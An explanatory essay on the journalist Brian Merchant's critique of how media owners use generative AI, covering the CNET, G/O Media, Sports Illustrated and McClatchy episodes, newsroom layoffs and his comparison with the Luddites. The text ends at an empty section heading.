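# Brian Merchant on generative AI in journalism and newsroom cuts

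## Who is Brian Merchant, and what did CNET and Gizmodo publish?

Brian Merchant is an American technology journalist who criticizes how media companies use generative AI, software that produces new text, images or sound from patterns learned from large amounts of existing material. Since late 2022, several publishers have used it to draft articles, and most have said this frees their journalists for better work. Merchant thinks it gives publishers cheap articles but harms journalists and readers.

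Merchant was writing about automation and work well before chatbots. He spent years as a writer and editor at Motherboard, the media company Vice's science and technology site. In 2019 he ran a project called Automaton at the technology site Gizmodo, where he "investigated and opined about automation, AI, and the future of work", according to his website. The Los Angeles Times made him its technology columnist in January 2023, according to an announcement reprinted in *LA Times hires Merchant as tech columnist* (Roush, 2023). The paper laid him off a year later. He then became journalist in residence at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. His project there was to examine the business models of AI companies, according to Roush's *Ex-LA Times tech columnist Merchant joining AI Now Institute*. Since February 2025 he has worked full time on his newsletter,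 Blood in the Machine, which shares its name with his 2023 book on the Luddites.

Merchant started at the Times the month the first big scandal over AI-written articles broke, at the technology site CNET. An AI-written article is one that a language model mainly drafted, whether or not a person edited it afterwards. The second big scandal came six months later at Gizmodo, where Merchant used to work.

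### How search-driven content earns money

CNET and Gizmodo published search-driven content, articles made chiefly to rank in search results and earn money from advertisements or commissions on purchases. For example, someone who searches Google for "What is Zelle?" might click on a page near the top of the results that explains the payment service and also carries advertisements or affiliate links, which earn the publisher a commission when a reader signs up for something. In January 2023 The Verge described how CNET's owner, a private-equity-style company called Red Ventures, had built its business on "high-intent" searches, the kind people make when they are about to spend money. Its main niche was credit cards. Affiliate-industry sites put the commission for one card signup at around $250, and The New York Times had reported sums of up to $900.

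As a made-up example, suppose that one visitor in a thousand signs up for a credit card and the publisher earns $250 for each signup. Each visit is then worth 25 cents, so an explainer that cost $200 to commission needs 800 visits to break even. If a language model drafts it and an editor spends $20 worth of time on it, it needs only 80. The publisher can then profit from pages on questions too minor to justify a writer's fee, and because each extra page costs so little, it has a reason to publish a great many.

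Peter Kafka of Vox pointed out early, in *AI-written articles* (2023), that any rival can use the same software to make the same page. He argued that the return therefore keeps shrinking as more people and bots join in, and that none of it builds lasting value for the publication. The publisher also depends on Google's goodwill. Around 2009 and 2010, "content farms" paid writers tiny sums for articles on popular search terms, which looked like a disaster for journalism until Google changed its algorithm to push low-quality pages down. The politics professor Dave Karpf recalled that episode in CJR's *Is AI software a partner for journalism, or a disaster?* (2023) and said that relying on monopolists to protect the public interest is not a great way to run a civilisation.

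### CNET

CBS bought CNET for $1.8 billion in 2008 and sold it to Red Ventures for $500 million in 2020. Under Red Ventures, the site published two stories every morning on the day's mortgage and refinance rates. Former employees told The Verge that a program called Wordsmith, nicknamed "Mortgotron", helped produce the mortgage coverage. Wordsmith inserts figures from a database into sentences that a person wrote in advance, an older kind of automation that the Associated Press has used for company earnings reports since the mid-2010s. A language model composes the sentences itself, so it can cover almost any subject but can also make kinds of errors that a template cannot.

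In November 2022 the personal-finance team, CNET Money, began testing the company's own language model. Editors wrote an outline, the model produced a draft, and editors expanded and corrected it. The stories had titles such as "Should You Break an Early CD for a Better Rate?" and ran under the byline "CNET Money Staff". Frank Landymore of the technology news site Futurism reported in January 2023 that readers had to click the byline to find the note about "automation technology", in a story quoted in Talking Biz News' *CNET is using AI to write stories*. Gael Breton, an online marketer, had also drawn attention to the articles. Gizmodo covered the affair and noted that a CNET reporter had assured readers a month earlier that ChatGPT "definitely can't do the job of a journalist".

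CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, replied that she preferred the term "AI assist", because an editor with expertise in the topic had reviewed and fact-checked every story. CNET took the word "Staff" out of the byline and moved the disclosure to where readers would see it.

Futurism then checked one of the articles that Guglielmo had held up as an example, an explainer on compound interest. The first mistake it reported, in *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023), was about a savings account. The explainer said that a saver who deposited $10,000 at 3% interest, compounded once a year, would "earn" $10,300 after a year. That figure is the total balance, including the original deposit. The saver would earn $300, so the explainer gave a figure about 34 times the actual interest.

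The second mistake was less obvious and perhaps worse for anyone who acted on it. The article said that a borrower with a $25,000 car loan at 4% pays a flat $1,000 in interest each year, but the borrower owes interest only on the remaining balance, which falls with every payment. Over five years of monthly payments, the interest comes to about $916 in the first year and $2,625 in total, compared with $5,000 by the article's method. A reader who believed the article would also not realize that paying a loan off early saves money. The article also wrongly said that one-year certificates of deposit compound only once, at the end of the term, when Chase sold one that compounded daily.

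Futurism compared the editor who passed all this to the safety drivers in self-driving cars, who soon lose concentration when the car does nearly all the work. An editor approving one fluent explainer after another may lose concentration in the same way. Nobody tested that idea at CNET, but it fits the facts better than the company's first account, which was that expert checking took care of the risk.

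CNET audited all 77 stories in the series, about 1% of what the site had published in the period, and corrected 41 of them, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. In her public statement for CNET, Guglielmo wrote that a small number needed substantial correction and that others had minor faults: incomplete company names, transposed numbers and vague language. A handful contained sentences or parts of sentences that closely resembled text published elsewhere. Either the editor had not used the plagiarism checker properly or the checker had missed them.

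The figure of 41 out of 77 became the best-known fact about the affair, but it counts a half-finished company name and a false account of how loans work as one correction each. Without a similar audit of explainers by CNET's own writers, no one can tell how much worse the machine's drafts were. The errors also came from a 2022 system much weaker than the models of 2026, so they are poor evidence of how often a current model would get a savings account wrong. The tucked-away disclosure, by contrast, was a decision by managers and would have been the same with a perfect model.

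CNET and its sister site Bankrate paused the program in January 2023. "We didn't do it in secret; we did it quietly," Guglielmo told staff on a call, in a remark repeated in The Shortcut's *CNET used AI to write articles for a year and a half*. In writing, she argued that such tools could give writers and editors more time to test products and report, that people make mistakes too, and that a site that reviews new technology ought to try it. Managers had already made the first argument to staff, promising that the software would take over the "dull SEO-friendly topics" (SEO, or search engine optimisation, means making pages rank high in search results). Former employees told The Verge that they instead saw colleagues leave and repeated layoffs. One said that people at CNET feared Red Ventures more than they feared AI.

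The pause was meant to be temporary, and Red Ventures soon reworked the tool, with better plagiarism checks and a score for "AI likeness". An executive told staff that the score was meant to ensure the text still read as human and would not "get tagged as being AI content", according to MediaPost's *CNET Retools Its AI Content Process*. That aim is hard to reconcile with CNET's public promises of openness. By March 2023, Guglielmo was moving to a new job in machine-learning strategy across Red Ventures. CNET later adopted a narrower policy under which AI would not write complete stories, but articles with a disclosure might include passages that a model had generated and an editor had checked.

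The damage to CNET's reputation lasted longer. In early 2024 Wikipedia's editors stopped treating CNET as a generally reliable source, after a discussion in which one editor, quoted by Harrison Dupré (2024), complained that CNET had attacked the journalists who caught it. That August Red Ventures sold the site to the publisher Ziff Davis for $100 million. Techdirt's *Dogged By ‘AI’ ClickBait Scandals, CNET (Once Valued At $1.8 Billion) Sold* (2024) compared that price with the site's $1.8 billion value in 2008. CNET had lost most of that value before it published any AI-written articles, so the scandal can explain only part of the fall. The articles were meant to attract search traffic, which has since declined. In November 2026 Ziff Davis reported 37% fewer visits through Google search, according to Dobler's *Ziff Davis* (2026).

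### G/O Media and the "Gizmodo Bot"

In 2023, Gizmodo's owner was G/O Media, which also owned The Onion, Deadspin and The A.V. Club, among other sites. At the end of June, days after laying off more than a dozen people, the company told staff that it would run a "modest" test of AI-written articles. Its editorial director, Merrill Brown, promised just a few stories built around lists and data. "These features aren't replacing work currently done by writers and editors," he wrote in an email quoted in TheWrap's *G/O Media Staffers ‘Appalled’ as Company Begins Testing AI-Created Content Across Sites*. He explained that if G/O could produce such pieces at scale, they would bring in a bigger audience "via search and promotion". The staff unions replied that years of disinvestment had given them no reason to believe him, and asked the company to drop the plan.

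The company went ahead on July 5. James Whitbrook, a deputy editor at Gizmodo and its science-fiction section, io9, received a note from his editor-in-chief saying that AI-written articles would appear within 12 hours. About ten minutes later, the site published "A Chronological List of Star Wars Movies & TV Shows" by "Gizmodo Bot". The Washington Post reported these events in a story excerpted in Synthedia's *Gizmodo the Latest Media Publisher to Notch a Generative AI Fail*. A staff member told the Post that the text came from the chatbots Google Bard and OpenAI's ChatGPT.

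The list was not in chronological order. It placed the series *The Clone Wars* after *The Rise of Skywalker*, although the series takes place decades earlier. Whitbrook sent his editor-in-chief 18 "concerns, corrections and comments". According to the Post passage quoted by Daily Kos, these included the omission of the series *Andor* and a 2008 film, badly formatted titles, repetitive descriptions, and the lack of any notice, apart from the byline, that AI had written the piece. In a letter to management, printed in full in Mediaite's *G/O Media Editor Tears Into Management*, he also objected that the company had closed the comments so that readers could not complain.

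The other bots did no better. Deadspin's bot ranked the most valuable sports franchises and opened every entry with the same sentence. Defector found that the list left out the Denver Broncos, who had sold for $4.65 billion the year before, and that the last four teams were out of order, with values of $2.71, $2.8, $2.6 and $2.9 billion. Early-2023 chatbots had these failings too, but an editor would have caught most of the errors in five minutes. CNET's editors had checked its drafts and missed errors, while Kafka reported that G/O's stories ran without any input from the company's editors or writers.

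The staff union told readers not to click on any byline ending in "Bot". A week later its parent union, the Writers Guild of America, East, demanded an immediate end to the articles and said G/O had refused to bargain over them (*WGAE Condemns Use of AI-Generated Articles*, 2023). G/O's spokesman called the trial a success and said the company had no plans to cut editorial jobs because of AI. Brown told Kafka he wanted to publish more AI-generated articles, but with top editors reviewing the next round. The chief executive, Jim Spanfeller, said the goal was to hire more journalists. According to an internal note, however, AI engines on their own were not yet factually reliable.

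The experiment partly worked by the measure that mattered to management. Google ranked the Star Wars list near the top for searches on the films for a few days, and then it sank. Gizmodo reporter Lauren Leffer said the list had drawn roughly 12,000 page views by the Friday, while a human-written story on NASA had drawn nearly 300,000 in 24 hours. Talking Biz News took her figures from the Post. Leffer meant the comparison as a rebuke, and it is a fair judgement on what readers want but a weaker one on the business, because the list cost almost nothing to produce. At an assumed $10 of advertising per thousand views, it would have earned $120, which would not cover a writer's day but would be nearly all profit.

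When Spanfeller ran Forbes.com, he told Kafka, his staff wrote about 200 of the roughly 5,000 items the site published each day, and those 200 brought in 85 to 90% of the page views. On those figures, the average staff story drew well over a hundred times as many page views as the average filler item. He expected AI-written articles to play the same minor role as this filler, and he did not think that they threatened journalism's existence.

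Brown's assurance that the bots replaced nobody's work may well have been true of a Star Wars list that no one at io9 had asked for, but G/O later fired Gizmodo's Spanish-language writers and replaced them with machine translations of the English articles, as Harrison Dupré recounts in *Quartz Fires All Writers After Move to AI Slop*. G/O sold Gizmodo to the European company Keleops in 2024, and over about two years it sold most of its other sites. Some of them kept publishing automated articles until around the time they were sold. "Jalopnik Bot" published on the company's car site until late February 2025, and at the business site Quartz, a "Quartz Intelligence Newsroom" moved from earnings reports to short news articles, some of which cited other AI-written pages as sources. When G/O sold Quartz to Redbrick, a Canadian software company, in 2025, everyone on the editorial staff lost their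 jobs except the editor-in-chief and the executive editor.

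## What does Merchant say publishers want from AI?

Merchant thinks publishers want AI mostly because it gets them more articles for less money and gives them more power over the people who write. He does not think it can do a good journalist's job. He made this case in pieces, in columns and interviews from 2023 and early 2024, and put together it goes roughly like this:

1. Managers choose whether a newsroom uses AI, and for what.
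2. The owners of many struggling publications care more about quick profit than about good journalism, and they were cutting staff and standards before they had AI.
3. AI gives these owners cheap articles. It also gives them leverage, because a writer has less room to ask for more money when the boss has a rough substitute.
4. So journalists lose pay, security and sometimes their jobs, while the gains go to technology companies and, to a lesser degree, to the owners.
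5. The cheap articles are worse than what journalists would have written, but these owners publish them anyway, because they earn money from clicks.
6. So readers get more bad articles, and fewer good ones from publications they used to trust.

He concludes that when such owners use AI, it speeds up a decline they had already started, which harms both journalists and readers.

Steps 1 to 4 are a claim about labour. Merchant told Robinson in *Why You Should Be a Luddite* (2024), an interview for the magazine Current Affairs, that "a robot is not coming for your job, management is". He had already described how AI could give management leverage over workers in *Your boss wants AI to replace you* (2023), a Los Angeles Times column from the Hollywood writers' strike. A screenwriter on the picket line expected studios to use AI to generate a script, however shoddy, and then hire writers to fix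 it at the lower rate for rewrites. Merchant thought executives in journalism saw the same opportunity.

Suppose a news site that pays a writer $200 for an explainer starts having a language model write the draft and offers her $80 to correct it. If correcting takes as long as writing did, she works the same hours for 40% of the pay. The site has cut her pay without firing anyone or needing a model that writes well. Merchant's claim about labour is therefore broader than substitution, where an employer cuts a job because AI now does the work. But he had less evidence for it in newsrooms than in Hollywood. The media workers in that column are mainly illustrators and freelancers, and much of what they describe is fear of what comes next.

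Steps 5 and 6 are a claim about the information ecosystem, meaning the publishers, platforms, sources and readers through which people find out what is true. The claim can be true even if nobody loses work. When Adweek reported that Google would pay small publishers a five-figure sum each year to produce articles with an unreleased AI tool, Merchant wrote that Google was "incentivizing the production of AI-generated slop", a comment included in Belshaw's *Humans and AI-generated news*. Google replied that it did not mean the tool to replace journalists. Even if true, that doesn't answer Merchant's complaint about what readers would find.

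Merchant connects the two claims by arguing that a single management decision harms both staff and readers. His example, from G/O Media, predates chatbots. The company's private-equity owner asked staff for more slideshows, which make readers click more times than an ordinary story does.

With AI, one of the two harms can happen without the other. A publisher could fire half its writers and publish AI-written articles that are just as accurate as theirs. This was hard to imagine with the chatbots of early 2023 but is easier to imagine now. Or it could spend the savings on reporting, as G/O's chief executive said he wanted to. Merchant's argument depends on owners of this kind not doing so, which is why he spends so much time on who the owners are.

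### Why executives buy AI

Merchant thinks AI-written articles are poor, and part of his explanation for why executives keep paying for them is that they fear falling behind competitors. In *Afraid of AI?*, published in the Los Angeles Times in March 2023, he argued that AI companies' warnings about their own products also work as advertising. He wrote that OpenAI was probably counting more on deals with large companies than on individual subscribers, and that a manager who believes AI will upend every industry has a reason to sign up before competitors do. He cited the historian David Noble, who found that fear of missing out drove much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s, with managers buying machines because they expected rivals to, whether or not the machines turned out to be useful.

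Merchant says publishers also want to save on labour. He expected many copywriters, coders and artists to find their work "not necessarily replaced but devalued" by cheaper AI services.

Executives did talk to investors in these terms. According to Gizmodo, the finance chief of the newspaper company Gannett said AI could "create efficiencies" that would help the company save at least $220 million a year. Ross Levinsohn, who ran Arena Group, the publisher of Sports Illustrated, said AI tools had already brought "productivity improvements". Neither promised layoffs, and executives tell investors about savings whatever they are buying, so these remarks support Merchant only modestly. A comment by G/O's Merrill Brown is stronger evidence. In an interview quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Bot Mess*, which took place after the botched Star Wars list, he still said AI content was "well-received by search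 engines".

Merchant doesn't say how much publishers are motivated by fear and how much by savings. An executive who buys AI in a panic may well save nothing, in which case the owners in step 4 don't gain much either. Merchant seems willing to accept that, since by the end of 2023 he was predicting that the whole strategy would almost certainly fail.

### Sports Illustrated

He made that prediction in the Los Angeles Times' *The depressing fall of Sports Illustrated reveals the real tragedy of AI* (2023), his fullest piece on AI in the media that year. Sports Illustrated once had 3 million subscribers. On November 27, 2023, Futurism, which had also exposed CNET's errors, reported that the magazine's website had published articles by authors who did not exist. The articles were badly written, and most were product reviews. Futurism traced the authors' portraits to a website that sells AI-generated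 faces. The biographies included invented hobbies and pets. In one, quoted by the journalism institute Poynter, the author loved yard games and spending time with his dog, Sam. A source told Futurism that the articles themselves were "absolutely AI-generated".

After Futurism contacted Arena Group, the authors disappeared from the site. Arena denied that AI had written the articles and blamed AdVon, the outside company that supplied them. Sports Illustrated said it was firing AdVon, as Bauder reported in *Sports Illustrated found publishing AI generated stories, photos and authors* (2023).

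Merchant spends a few paragraphs on this, then turns to the magazine's history. Its revenue and subscriptions fell during the 2010s, as they did across print media. It cut staff repeatedly and went from weekly to monthly. Authentic Brands Group, which makes its money by licensing well-known names, bought the magazine and then sold Arena a ten-year licence to publish it. Authentic Brands also put the magazine's name on dietary supplements and an online casino, and said it had doubled the brand's earnings.

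The licence matters because it committed Arena to a large fee before it had paid any writers. The fee was $3.75 million a quarter, or $15 million a year, according to Emerson Today's *'Sports Illustrated' Fall Could Lead to New Sports Journalism, Says Rodzvilla*. If advertising brought in $10 per thousand page views, Arena would have needed 1.5 billion views a year to cover the fee. Arena was also renting the name, so it had less reason than an owner to worry about the name's value in twenty years.

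Arena aimed to publish a large volume of articles. It ran hundreds of sites about individual teams, using low-paid writers who were not on staff, and set weekly article quotas while it continued to fire editors and staff. A former Sports Illustrated writer recalled in Uni Watch (2023) that most of their colleagues there had lost their jobs at the same time, and that most of the others had left since. The plan predated the chatbots. Arena used to be called TheMaven, and Defector described the company's fascination with a model in which anyone could submit a story, a few editors and search specialists would polish it, and the writer would earn money if Google sent enough readers. Levinsohn, who called this "gravitas with scale", had planned to try it at the Los Angeles Times in 2017.

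Merchant treats AI as "an arrow out of the same quiver" as the layoffs and the cheap freelancers. He sees executives trying to get the last bit of value out of something they had already broken, rather than looking ahead. He says the tragedy of AI is that it takes every "gross, callous move" by which managers degrade the work and "promises to accelerate it", not that it might replace good journalists. He writes that journalists should be angry because their managers think so little of their work that they would rather have slop.

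This is a more careful claim than "AI is killing magazines", and the history of Sports Illustrated supports most of it, but there is less evidence that AI sped up the decline. Merchant would need to show that something got worse faster once AI arrived, and his evidence is a batch of product reviews. The larger blow came two months later, when the magazine moved to lay off most of its staff because Arena had missed a licence payment. That fits his account of the owners very well, but it had nothing to do with AI.

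In the same 2023 column, Merchant groups CNET and G/O Media with BuzzFeed and Gannett. He argues that each was in trouble before it used AI, and that each had an owner more interested in "gaming the algorithm" than in a good publication. He writes that G/O had a "nakedly profit-seeking agenda" long before the Star Wars list, and that CNET's owner, Red Ventures, is believed to have used AI to speed up the search business it already had. Merchant also declares a personal stake as a former Gizmodo writer and an avid reader of Deadspin and The A.V. Club, and the column is partly a lament for those sites.

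The pattern fits CNET and G/O well. It fits BuzzFeed less well, because Merchant doesn't show that its announcement of AI-generated quizzes led to the later closure of its news division, only that one came before the other. He is also a little hard on CNET when he says that it did not disclose its AI-generated stories, since readers could find a note by clicking on the byline. A bigger problem is that he drew his examples from that year's scandals. Publishers with careless owners are more likely to have scandals, so his examples would tend to involve careless owners even if plenty of other publishers were using AI sensibly.

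### What if people wrote the articles?

Arena said AdVon had assured it that people wrote and edited the articles, some of them under pen names. Merchant reports this denial in one sentence and then proceeds as if it were false. He may be right to do so, because Arena was repeating the word of the supplier it was blaming, Futurism had sources who said the opposite, and the faces were artificial in any case. Uni Watch called the denial "incomplete and unconvincing". Still, the column relies on a disputed fact, which raises the question of how much of its argument holds if Arena was telling the truth.

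Even if no language model was used, Arena would still have cut its staff, bought articles from an outside company and published them under the names of people who did not exist. Readers looking for buying advice would still have got low-quality reviews from fake reviewers. Merchant's view of the owners might even look stronger, since they would have done all this without a language model.

If badly paid people wrote the Sports Illustrated reviews, the case would not support steps 3 and 5. It would be an example of outsourcing, with AI supplying only the portraits. Merchant would also face an awkward question. If badly paid people can write reviews so poor that readers think a machine wrote them, how much worse can AI make things? The most likely answer is that AI makes such articles even cheaper, so publishers can put out far more of them. That is plausible, and G/O said it hoped to do this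 with its lists, but the Sports Illustrated reviews could not be evidence for it.

A later incident at the magazine fits Merchant's argument better. Sports Illustrated took down articles after a contributor used AI to plagiarise the sports business site Sportico, according to Awful Announcing. The editor-in-chief stressed that the contributor worked for "On SI", which he did not want people to confuse with the magazine itself, although the company relied on On SI's articles to bring in advertising. This incident did involve both AI and the cheap contributor network. Managers had set up a system that rewarded quick copy, and they then disowned the person who produced it. But the contributor decided to use AI, so the managers' responsibility was less direct than in step 1.

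### What he takes from the Luddites

Merchant's focus on managers comes largely from *Blood in the Machine*, his history of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s to protest how factory owners used them. Many were skilled machine operators, and he argues that they objected to machinery "hurtful to commonality" (roughly, harmful to the community) rather than to technology itself. In his Washington Post essay *I've always loved tech. Now, I'm a Luddite*, Merchant (2023) wrote that hosiers, the merchants who controlled the stocking trade, used machines less to replace workers than to make their skills unnecessary and push down their wages. He added that "digital media bosses" were using AI in much the same way.

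Stockings show how this worked. A framework knitter made a proper stocking in one seamless piece, shaped to the leg, and the law required a seven-year apprenticeship. The wide frame, which arrived in 1776, had more needles and produced a broad sheet of fabric, according to the history site Knitting Together. Workers could cut stocking shapes out of the sheet and sew them up. The results were cheap and shoddy, according to the historian Binfield (2004) in *Writings of the Luddites*, and employers could use "colts", workers who had not finished an apprenticeship. Sellers passed these "cut-ups" off as the better kind, according to the University of Nottingham. On March 11, 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold smashed several wide frames in the first attack to use the name Ludd.

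This closely resembles the Sports Illustrated case. In both, someone used cheaper labour to make a worse product and sold it under the good product's name, which also hurt the people still doing the work properly.

Merchant also describes how cloth workers asked the hosiers to adopt a machine that counted the threads in a garment, so that the workers could prove their work was good. The hosiers refused, "preferring to retain the unilateral power to determine the quality" themselves, according to a passage of his book quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *Blood in the Machine*. Merchant argues that employers wanted new machines only when the machines lowered wages. The story also links his two claims, since an employer who doesn't want to know how good the work is will not protect the worker or the customer.

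The comparison is weaker on causes. Binfield writes that machines were not the only or even the major threat to the textile workers. The war with France had closed export markets, and famine had driven up the price of food. Workers attacked the machines because they could reach them. Luddism faded when the government lifted the trade restrictions and sent in soldiers and spies, food prices eased, and some employers made concessions. Binfield also objects to using the word "Luddism" outside its own time, which would rule out most of Merchant's uses of it. That seems too strict to me as a rule for argument, but his history gives fair reason not to blame machines for a slump. Merchant mostly avoids doing so in the Sports Illustrated column, where he traces the start of the magazine's troubles to lost print revenue.

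News also differs from stockings in ways that affect Merchant's argument. Cut-ups were at least cheaper to buy, but readers of a free AI-written explainer get no discount to offset the drop in quality, which helps his case. On the other hand, each pair of cut-ups could take a sale from a skilled knitter, while something like the Star Wars list may take no work from anyone. A wide frame could also make stocking fabric without the old-fashioned knitters, whereas a language model can rewrite what reporters have found out, but somebody still has to attend the council meeting or ring the coach. A publisher that replaces its reporters with AI rewriting therefore depends on other publishers' reporters, a problem the hosiers didn't really have.

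Merchant admits that conditions have changed in at least one respect, since journalists can legally form unions and the Luddites could not. He also relies on a similarity that may not last. In Scientific American's *What the Luddites Can Teach Us about AI*, he said that the technology in both periods was not "quite there yet", so employers got more out of it as a bargaining threat. In 99% Invisible's *Blood in the Machine*, he said that the machines of the 1810s could not replace workers entirely but could make "a shoddy substitute", and that few power looms were running when people first grew angry about them. The looms improved and spread, and language models have improved a great deal since 2023. As the models improve, it gets harder to argue that a cheap article must be a bad one, but a manager's threat to replace journalists with them becomes more believable.

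## Has AI cut newsroom jobs and made news less reliable?

AI has replaced some writers, mostly at companies that publish search-driven content. It is harder to blame AI for the biggest newsroom layoffs since 2023, because those publishers had other money troubles. AI-written articles in American newspapers seem to contain more false claims than other articles, and newspapers rarely tell readers which ones AI wrote.

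AI can lead to job losses for journalists in three ways. Employers can have AI do the work. They can blame AI for cuts they made for other reasons. Or AI search tools can answer people's questions directly, so that fewer people visit news sites and the sites earn less. A newsroom can lose staff this third way without using AI. This matters for Merchant's argument because he blames managers, who have little control over what Google does.

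### Writers whom AI replaced

Clickout Media, which buys publications and earns money from casino links, is the clearest case of AI replacing writers. The company made Ben Touati, a freelance writer for its German operation, redundant, but AI-written articles kept appearing under his name, as Waugh reported in *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* (2026). Clickout later put another person's name on them. Touati called the experience a "slap in the face". The company said it used AI "where appropriate in tandem with human checks and edits". Waugh reported that in many other cases Clickout replaced its writers with made-up AI reporters, some of whose portraits still had "ChatGPT" in the file name.

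Another case is G/O Media, which replaced Gizmodo's Spanish-language writers with machine translation. Both companies wanted cheap text and didn't need new reporting, so these cases fit Merchant's account of careless owners well. They are weaker evidence about papers that depend on original reporting.

Merchant has gathered many more cases from outside newsrooms in *AI Killed My Job*, a newsletter series of "real-life stories of how AI is impacting working people's lives". The series had covered tech workers, translators and artists before he turned in December 2025 to copywriters, who write advertising and marketing text. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry*, writes that this instalment had accounts from 12 copywriters whose careers AI writing tools had devastated. One described going from feeling valued to being "relegated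 to someone who edits AI". Merchant had predicted this in 2023, when he wrote that bosses would pay writers less to fix a machine's draft.

Merchant found these people by asking for stories from workers who had lost jobs to AI. In planckscnst's *Willison on Merchant's "Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry"*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, Willison objected that Merchant therefore got exactly those stories. But a full-time copywriter in the same thread said his clients try AI, fail to get a result they like, and then hire him for the same amount of work as before, at 2025 rates.

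The accounts are still good evidence of how the damage happens. Job statistics can miss a copywriter who now corrects drafts for half her old fee, because she still counts as employed. But Merchant could have found 12 such people whether AI had hurt 1% of copywriters or 90%. Freelancers also often don't know why a client stopped calling. According to the introduction to Bateman and Merchant's *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), a podcast interview, he has now interviewed hundreds of workers. Those interviews give him a much richer picture of what bosses do with AI, but they still can't show how common these experiences are, because the workers answered a call for stories.

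### Layoffs with other explanations

AI did not replace Merchant when the Los Angeles Times laid him off in January 2024. The paper cut at least 115 people, more than a fifth of its newsroom, and its owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, said it was losing $30 million to $40 million a year. CNET cut about a dozen people in March 2023, and executives told staff they needed to simplify the company's operations. CNET had paused its AI-written articles weeks earlier, so AI is very unlikely to have been doing those people's work.

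Newspapers were losing money long before chatbots. In *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts how they lost most of their print advertising and then struggled to compete online, where a few technology companies take most of the advertising money. That should be the default explanation for most layoffs of the past three years unless there is better evidence for another.

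It is hard to find newsrooms that have used AI as a pretext for layoffs in the strict sense. A technology company may impress investors by saying that AI made workers unnecessary, but a newspaper that says so annoys its readers and may break its union contract. The nearest case is Business Insider, which cut 21% of its staff in May 2025. Its chief executive, Barbara Peng, told employees that the company had to be able to survive "extreme traffic drops outside of our control", and also that it was going "all-in on AI". The need to survive traffic drops is a reason for layoffs, but going "all-in on AI" sounds more like a plan for afterwards.

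Smith (2026) argues in *The Scapegoat* that managers use AI to win acceptance for things they could have done anyway. This is a looser version of the pretext argument and close to Merchant's view of managers. Smith's example is the newspaper chain McClatchy, which uses AI to repackage its reporters' stories, a job he says it could have given to interns. But AI is more than an excuse here, because interns cost far more per article than a language model does.

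Peng's remark about traffic points to the third route. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of their visits to Google pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% for pages without one. The two kinds of search may differ, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap. Still, losing even a quarter of its clicks would be very serious for a site that depends on search. The damage can also spread to publishers that don't depend on search. Tani (2026) reports in *It's bots vs. reporters at the AP* that the Associated Press, which sells its stories to local newspapers, has been looking for new income as those customers shrink.

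### The McClatchy layoffs

These causes are very hard to separate at McClatchy, which owns 29 daily papers, including the Miami Herald and The Kansas City Star. On September 10, 2026, it laid off more than 90 members of the NewsGuild, the main union for American newspaper staff, according to the union's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026). They worked at 17 publications and made up about 40% of the company's NewsGuild employees. The Idaho Statesman lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors.

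McClatchy's management told staff that revenue from consumers had fallen 41% while spending on local news had stayed flat, Patton reported in *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* (2026). Someone close to the decision told The New York Times that the cuts were not about AI. The company also told the Idaho union that inability to pay wages was not the reason, according to Mills Rodrigo. That does not necessarily mean it could have kept everyone, because an American employer that claims inability to pay in bargaining may have to show the union its financial records, which gives companies a good reason to avoid the claim.

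Two months later, executives gave a bleaker account at an online staff meeting. Paid digital subscribers had fallen 17% in a year and site visitors 39%, according to a recording described in Keierleber's *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (2026). The chief operating officer, Jeff Dorsey, presented a plan to automate "non-core as well as core functions" and "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat". Debt payments already take much of the company's profit, according to Abu-Fadel's *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs* (2026), an article that discloses at the end that AI drafted it.

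McClatchy went bankrupt in 2020, before this software existed, and a hedge fund bought it. Its debt and falling readership are enough to explain why it wanted to cut costs, but AI may have influenced how deeply it felt able to cut. Suppose a paper publishes 100 original stories a week and lays off a quarter of its reporters. It now publishes about 75, but if AI writes 25 alternate versions of them, the website still gets 100 articles. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at McClatchy's Sacramento Bee, told Columbia Journalism Review in *McClatchy's post-layoff future* that her union contract bars layoffs that result "directly" from AI, and that the word leaves a lot of wiggle room. It would be hard to show that AI directly caused layoffs like those in the example.

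### Does AI free reporters for better work?

Managers say AI gives journalists more time for original reporting, and this could be true at a small paper. If a reporter spends two hours of an eight-hour day writing, software that drafts articles from her notes could give her time to attend another council meeting. The Plain Dealer in Cleveland has "AI rewrite specialists" who have almost eliminated writing from some reporters' workloads, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

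Aimee Rinehart, who manages AI products at the Associated Press, defended this approach in internal messages that Tani published. She argued that few people are good at both reporting and writing, and that many editors would prefer an AI-written article to a human one. She wrote that resistance "is futile". One AP reporter called the disdain for human writing "insulting and abhorrent". The AP said the exchange did not reflect its overall position and that it allows AI for tasks such as translation and transcription.

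The argument only works if checking the draft takes less time than writing it and the owner then keeps the reporter. McClatchy did badly on both counts. Several of its journalists said that its AI tool added to their work because they had to correct its output, according to What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*. In the spring McClatchy could fairly reply that it had 35 more reporter positions than a year earlier, but in September it laid off staff including The Charlotte Observer's only two investigative reporters and the reporter who covered Tacoma's city hall.

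However, McClatchy's tool makes extra versions of finished stories, while Cleveland's software drafts stories from notes, so McClatchy's trouble doesn't prove that Cleveland's approach fails. The test of Cleveland's approach would be whether its reporters uncover more than they used to. The Plain Dealer's owner, Advance, has given some reason to doubt its priorities. Its local sites have published more than 17,000 articles promoting gambling in under five years, according to a count by the journalist Judd Legum reported in Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026).

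Tani thinks the managers are backing the wrong uses of AI. He argues that AI helps most when it lets journalists do something they couldn't, such as get instant transcripts or find stories in languages they can't read, and that software that saves "a few proud writers" a few minutes on their copy is worth much less. This seems right, and the tools that give journalists new abilities are the best evidence for the managers' case, but staff aren't fighting over those tools.

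### McClatchy's rewriting tool

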